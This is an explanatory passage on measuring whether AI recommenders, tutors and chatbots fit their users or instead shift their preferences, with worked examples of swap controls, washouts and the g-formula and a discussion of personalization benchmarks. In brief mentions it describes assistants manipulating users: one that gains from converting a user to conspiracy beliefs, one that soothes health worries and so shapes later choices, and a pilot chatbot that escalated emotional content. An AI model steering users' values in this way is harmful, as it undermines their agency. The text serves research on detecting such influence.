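Tomašev and colleagues proved that, for one person and one assistant under steady change, any increase in the pull makes the combined outcome worse. In simulations of 1,000 people who also influenced one another, a stronger pull lowered average utility and slowed recovery from sudden changes in the environment. After an extreme change, people with a strong pull stayed badly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily.

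The last column of the table helps explain why they kept using them. People in the model use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their values, and in the long run the strength of the pull doesn't affect how close it is. A person whose assistant keeps her values far behind the environment therefore sees as good a match as one whose assistant hardly affects her. Realized match fails here too, because the system slows a change instead of causing one.

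The finding depends heavily on how the model defines utility. In the model, people do best when they match their environment, so anything that slows their adaptation is harmful almost by definition. But if society were becoming crueler, slowing that adaptation would protect people from a bad change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity and say they make no ethical prescriptions. Their model gives good reason not to assume that old preferences are always safe, but it doesn't show that new ones are better.

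Faster updating offsets much of the pull, as the last row of the table shows. But an assistant that updates instantly serves the person as she is now, and if it also gains from changing her, this creates the problem that Bob illustrates. The simulated assistants have no such incentive. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the pull when a person's values fit her environment badly. An assistant could do this only if it knew which values fit, so its designers would still have to choose a privileged standard.

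### What AI companies tell their models to do

AI companies have to give their models some guidance before philosophers agree on which version of the user to serve. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The revision is organized around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

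Human agency differs from satisfaction. A chatbot that gave a pupil every answer might please her and still leave her less able to act for herself, as GPT Base did in the Turkish trial. Agency can also conflict with faithfulness to a person's intent when that intent changes. For the woman who asked for fast food, faithfulness to her intent could mean following either instruction, and it isn't obvious which better supports her agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of the new examples because several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

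Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while encouraging her to have other sources.

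A standard based on what users endorse on reflection is harder to satisfy with flattery than one based on what they want at the moment. But it doesn't specify which version of the user does the reflecting. Bob the conspiracy theorist might reflect for a long time and endorse his conversion. An assistant could ask the woman who wanted fast food which of her instructions she endorses on reflection, but if it had spent months soothing her worries about her health, it would already have influenced her answer.

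## Tests that separate fit from induced drift

Even after choosing which version of a user to serve, researchers need a test to tell whether a system suited that version or changed her into someone it suited better. The tests they can run depend on the kind of system.

| System | Is the drift wanted? | Can it be reversed? | Usable baseline | Outside criterion | Feasible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
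| Pacemakers | No | Often partly, by pacing along another route | Another pacing method; no pacing only for patients who don't need it | Ejection fraction, survival | Randomized pacing methods |
| Simulated recommenders | The designers decide | Yes, by restarting the simulation | Anything the designers can program | None beyond their own assumptions | All of them |
| Feeds, videos and ads | Rarely | Ad habits perhaps; opinions on X did not return within seven weeks | The existing system or a chronological feed | Surveys of beliefs; none for taste | Randomized feeds, a post-period, bots |
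| Tutors | Yes for skill, no for reliance | Skills fade without practice, and reliance may fade too | Classes without the tutor | An exam without help | Randomized classes, delayed exams |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Yes, if control improves | Usually, by relearning | A fixed or earlier decoder | A target on the screen | Freezing, replaying or restoring a decoder |
| Prediction models | Yes, if it prevents harm | Not for a patient who has died | Hospitals without the model | Deaths, defaults | Randomized access |
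| Chatbots | Yes for learning, no for dependence | Largely untested | An unpersonalized chatbot or none | Coping without the chatbot | Randomized arms, swapped profiles, removal |

Tutoring systems are among the easiest to judge, because a school can withhold the tutor from some classes and give every class the same exam, taken without the tutor's help. Feeds are among the hardest, because most adults on a platform have already had a ranked feed for years and no exam can show whether someone's tastes are right.

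### Which arms to compare

Suppose researchers measure how a chatbot affects people's willingness to ask chatbots for personal advice. They use a ten-point scale, and every arm starts at 5.0. Besides the usual arms, they include one in which the chatbot has the profile of a different user with similar concerns.

| Arm | Score after a month | Rise over the row above | Source of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
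| No chatbot | 5.2 | 0.2 (from the start) | Natural drift |
| Unpersonalized chatbot | 5.8 | 0.6 | Exposure to a chatbot |
| Chatbot with another user's profile | 5.9 | 0.1 | Having any such profile |
| Chatbot with the user's own profile | 6.0 | 0.1 | The user's own information |

Researchers isolate the effect of exposure by comparing an unpersonalized chatbot with no chatbot, and the effect of personalization by comparing a personalized chatbot with the unpersonalized one. Personalization accounts for only 0.2 of the total rise of 1.0.

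These scores describe the user, so they measure drift. To measure personal fit, researchers would compare how well replies in the personalized and unpersonalized arms meet a standard set before the trial, such as goals each person wrote down. Ratings at the end of the month would not work, because personalization may have changed what people rate highly.

These comparisons assume that the arms differ only in the way the researchers intended, and that similar people stay in each. In the DeepMind trial, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session completed all five, and Akbulut and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the arms. An arm without the system is no longer a valid control if its members start using a similar system elsewhere.

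### Giving one user the system fitted to another

If a system really fits one person, it should work less well for someone else. Researchers can check this with a *swap control*, in which they replace one user's history with another's and measure the drop in performance.

The size of the drop depends heavily on whose history is used. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that uses six items from a user's history to sort news articles into 15 categories. The table shows its accuracy with different histories. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

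| History | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| None, in a model trained without them | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

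The model does 10 points better with a user's own history than with a random user's. Most of that gap comes from the wrong history misleading the model, since a model that never had any history beats the one with a random user's history by 7.9 points. Topic also matters a great deal. When the model was given only the categories of the six articles, the user's own categories still beat a random user's by 8.7 points.

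Romanova and colleagues also tested users whose data the model had not seen in training. For these users, the lead over a similar user's history was only 0.65 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2), compared with 3.2 points for users it had seen. Part of the apparent fit may therefore come from the model memorizing particular users, although the interval is also consistent with a small real benefit.

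Swapping one user's history for another's identifies personal fit only if the histories are alike in everything except the person, which is hard to arrange. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses replacements ranging from other users' whole profiles to single records with matching content, and cautions that even these comparisons don't identify a causal effect of the user's identity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues swapped profiles and also gave models earlier conversations that did or did not match the user, which helps distinguish between what a model takes from a profile and what it picks up in conversation.

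These tests can reveal fit but not drift, because nobody in them reacts to receiving the wrong system. A swap with real people can reveal both if researchers measure repeatedly. In the earlier music example, the service that always played 0.9 would have suited someone else. At first it matches the listener much worse than a service fitted to her, and that gap measures fit. The gap then almost closes because her taste moves toward 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the end would conclude that fitting the service to her had been pointless.

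### Judging by an earlier or counterfactual taste

Carroll and colleagues' penalties can also serve as a test. The difference between a system's score under users' current taste and its score under the taste they would have had without its influence reflects induced drift. If the comparison uses their earlier taste instead, the difference also includes natural drift.

These tests also require an estimate of the counterfactual taste. A randomized trial gives only a group average, which can hide opposite changes in individual users. Estimating the counterfactual for each user requires a model of how tastes change, and such a model can be badly wrong, as Carroll and colleagues found with their own forecasts.

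### Removing the system or freezing one side

A washout identifies the part of the drift that lasts. Measuring late understates the change, as in Google's post-periods. For example, an effect of 0.40 that halves every week shrinks to 0.05 after three weeks.

A washout also assumes that people return to their earlier conditions. Users of X who had followed new accounts did not return to theirs, and people who lose access to one chatbot may open another.

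Freezing either the system or the user shows what the other contributes. If a music service stops updating its model for some users and their skip rate keeps falling, the users or their surroundings must have changed, because the model has learned nothing new. Separating induced from natural drift still requires a comparison group without the service. Researchers can also freeze the user by testing new versions of a system on recorded behavior, but this has the same limits as replaying brain signals.

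When we freeze one side, we assume the other changes as it would if both were changing, but users often learn more easily when the decoder is steady.

### Using an outside criterion

An unaided exam can show that a pupil has improved but not why, so researchers still need a comparison group. They also have to assume that the criterion captures what matters. In the PACE trial, for example, a normal average ejection fraction hid some of the harm.

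A criterion can also stop being independent. If designers train a tutor to raise scores on one exam, it may drill the questions that usually appear there, and scores will then rise more than skill does. Musical taste may have no independent criterion.

### How adjusting for current taste hides the drift

Analysts who can't run an experiment often compare similar users. If the system has changed users' current taste, matching on that taste can remove the effect the analysts are looking for.

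Suppose a music service randomly gives half its users a new recommender, which raises the chance that a user's taste shifts toward electronic music from 0.2 to 0.8. The match score is 0.4 for a user whose taste has not shifted and 0.9 for one whose taste has, whichever recommender she uses. The average scores are:

old recommender: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

new recommender: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

The randomized test shows a gain of 0.3. The gain disappears if an analyst compares only users with the same current taste, because those with shifted tastes score 0.9 under both recommenders and the others score 0.4 under both.

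Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The new recommender suits neither kind of user better than the old one did. It only produces more users of the kind that scores highly, so the whole gain is induced drift. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, explain that a comparison like the analyst's can show the effect that does not pass through the matched variable. Here that effect is the improvement in fit, which is zero.

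The same adjustment can distort the results of a randomized trial. Akbulut and colleagues checked that their results held when they controlled for participants' use of other AI systems. If talking to the study's chatbot led people to use other chatbots more, controlling for that use would remove part of the effect from the estimate. Their main results don't depend on the adjustment.

### Treatment-confounder feedback

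Adjustment can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Hernán and Robins describe a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which treatment has no effect on the final health score. But treatment in the first month raises some people's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, and the chance of treatment in the second month depends on that count. People treated in both months score 13.3 points lower than people never treated. Among people with the same CD4 count, they still score 8 points lower.

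The 8-point gap appears because the same low count means different things in the two groups. A low count despite treatment probably indicates a severely weakened immune system, while a low count without treatment may not. Similarly, a listener whose taste has not changed after months with a service may be unusually set in her ways, while one whose taste has not changed without it may be ordinary.

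Epidemiologists call this pattern *treatment-confounder feedback*. The confounder here is the CD4 count, which guides later treatment and is itself changed by earlier treatment. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) gives an example from kidney disease, in which doctors choose each dose of the drug epoetin based on the patient's hemoglobin level, which earlier doses have changed. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) describes the same loop for students whose knowledge affects what help they get next. Personalization usually has this feedback by design.

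### The g-formula for two months

James Robins published a solution in 1986, the *g-formula*. It keeps the adjustment for the confounder but lets the confounder vary as it would under the treatment in question. For two periods, the expected outcome of a treatment sequence is:

sum over tastes of (average score for users with that taste and that sequence) × (chance of that taste after the first treatment in the sequence)

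Suppose the music service assigns the new recommender at random in the first month, as before. In the second month it gives the recommender to 90 percent of users whose taste has shifted and 30 percent of the others. An analyst wants to compare having it in both months with never having it. The g-formula gives:

both months: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80

neither month: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50

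The table compares this with two simpler methods.

| Method | Both months | Neither month | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups directly | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Give both groups the same mix of tastes, half shifted and half not | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Use the g-formula | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The direct comparison overstates the gain because the service kept the recommender on for users who already scored well. Giving both groups the same mix of tastes removes this bias but also removes the drift. Only the g-formula recovers the 0.30 that a randomized comparison would give.

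*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) shows how misleading the simpler methods can be with an example of 15,000 invented people whose outcomes under every treatment are known. Treatment in both periods lowers their risk from 66 to 48 percent. A direct comparison makes treatment look harmful, with risks of 51 percent for the treated and 39 percent for the untreated. Ordinary adjustment makes it appear to have no effect, with both risks at 59 percent. The g-formula gives the true risks.

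The method requires data on everything that influenced both the second decision and the outcome. For each taste, it also requires some users who followed each sequence. If the service gave the recommender in the second month to every user whose taste had shifted, nobody could tell how those users would have scored without it. A platform can help by recording every input to its decisions and randomizing some of those decisions. But users also decide how much to use the service, and the platform can only estimate their taste.

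Longer periods require more assumptions, because 100 monthly decisions allow 2^100 possible sequences and no study could observe them all. So analysts simplify the sequences or fit statistical models. *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, an analysis of a therapy app, does both. It sorts people into four patterns by whether they completed few or many lessons in each half of a six-week program, then applies the g-formula with statistical models.

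### Benchmarks that script the user's changes

Developers often test personalization with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Several recent benchmarks include users whose preferences change. These benchmarks measure whether an assistant keeps up with the changes, but they can't show whether the assistant would have caused them.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model being tested reads the history and picks one of five replies. When the question is about a changed preference, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

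The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of questions correctly. On average, 29.2 percent of the models' wrong answers suited the outdated preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. Li and colleagues also gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra 27 percent. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 11 and 22 points, so working out what the life event implied accounted for much of the difficulty.

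The benchmark is a useful test of fit to a changing person, but its rule for preference change excludes induced drift. A user's new preferences depend on her old ones, the links between them and a generated life event, not on the assistant's replies. The model under test also answers only after the history is complete, so a model that would have talked the user into a new preference gets the same score as one that would have left her alone. The correct answer is always the one that suits her current preference, so following a change would count as success even if an assistant had caused it.

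For their benchmark in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) also planned each simulated user's changes in advance. The benchmark tests whether assistants act on a remembered preference, check it first or revise it. When eight models wrote their own replies, they used a suitable strategy 83 percent of the time for settled preferences, but only 37 percent for uncertain ones and 48 percent for revised ones. They usually kept acting on the old preference. An assistant that did this for months might keep a real person's tastes from changing, but it can't affect a simulated user's planned changes.

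Li and colleagues describe three related benchmarks. PERMA follows preferences that emerge or become more detailed as users complete tasks, Memora frequently revises and deletes facts about the user, and STALE includes later remarks that make earlier ones out of date. By their description, these benchmarks also measure memory and updating. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025) propose a test closer to a real loop, in which simulated shoppers talk to an assistant over repeated sessions. They suggest scoring its recommendations for relevance, diversity and novelty. A rise in relevance would still not show whether the assistant had learned the shopper's preferences or changed them.

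To detect induced drift, a benchmark would need simulated users whose preferences can change in response to the assistant. Developers could then give two copies of the same user the same life events, pair each copy with a different assistant, and compare their final preferences. The result would depend on the developers' assumptions about how easily people change, as in simulations of recommenders.

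### How much people change in two weeks

Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to make their simulated users realistic. In each of seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether they had had the experience and rated the same six preferences again.

Of 470 events that had happened or were underway, 17.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9) came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure would be 69.6 percent with a one-point cutoff and 6.6 percent with a four-point cutoff.

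These figures are a rough measure of natural drift, and they suggest it would be a mistake to survey a chatbot's users twice and attribute every change to the chatbot. If a chatbot raised the share of people with a large change from 17.5 to 22.5 percent, a trial would need about 1,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

The 17.5 percent is probably too high for preferences in general, because participants chose preferences that they expected the event to affect. Some of the change may also come from people using the rating scale inconsistently. The main estimate leaves out delayed and canceled events, which could have shown how much ratings change when the event doesn't happen. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 86.9 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Many of them probably used AI regularly, so the changes may include some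 drift caused by AI.

Participants also forecast their own future ratings. Other studies could easily collect a similar personal baseline by asking people, before they start using a system, what they expect to like in three months. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's tastes changed more than they had expected. Using such forecasts as a baseline would therefore understate natural drift and overstate the system's influence.

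### What limits these tests

Baselines unaffected by past AI use are becoming scarce. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. Medical researchers sometimes avoid the effects of past treatment by studying only people who have never had it, an approach Hernán and Robins call a new-user design. For chatbots, such people will increasingly be children or adults who have chosen not to use them, and neither group represents everyone else. Asking people about their past use and adjusting for it is only a partial solution, because Hernán and Robins warn that even random errors in these reports can make a treatment with no effect appear to have one.

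People also influence one another. Suppose a recommender moves its users' tastes by 0.20 directly and by up to 0.10 more through friends, depending on how many of those friends have it. In a trial that gives it to a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends have it, so both arms move by 0.05 through friends. The difference between the arms is 0.20, but giving the recommender to everyone would move tastes by 0.30. Randomizing whole schools or groups of friends would capture more of the effect through friends, though it requires many more people.

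Slow changes are even harder to measure. The controlled chatbot studies that Mitchell and colleagues give as examples lasted three to twelve weeks, but people may use these systems for decades. People who volunteer for longer studies may not be typical users, and a ten-year study would probably outlast the system it tested.

Withholding a system can be unethical if people need it, as many pacemaker patients do. A company that is releasing a new feature gradually can randomize who gets it first. Everyone still gets the feature eventually, so the comparison group is temporary and the test can't reveal slow effects.

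A trial that deliberately induces change could also harm its participants by making them more dependent or more extreme. Before their main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. They changed its instructions in every arm to prevent this. The new instructions protected participants, but they also mean the trial can't show how a chatbot without them would have affected people.
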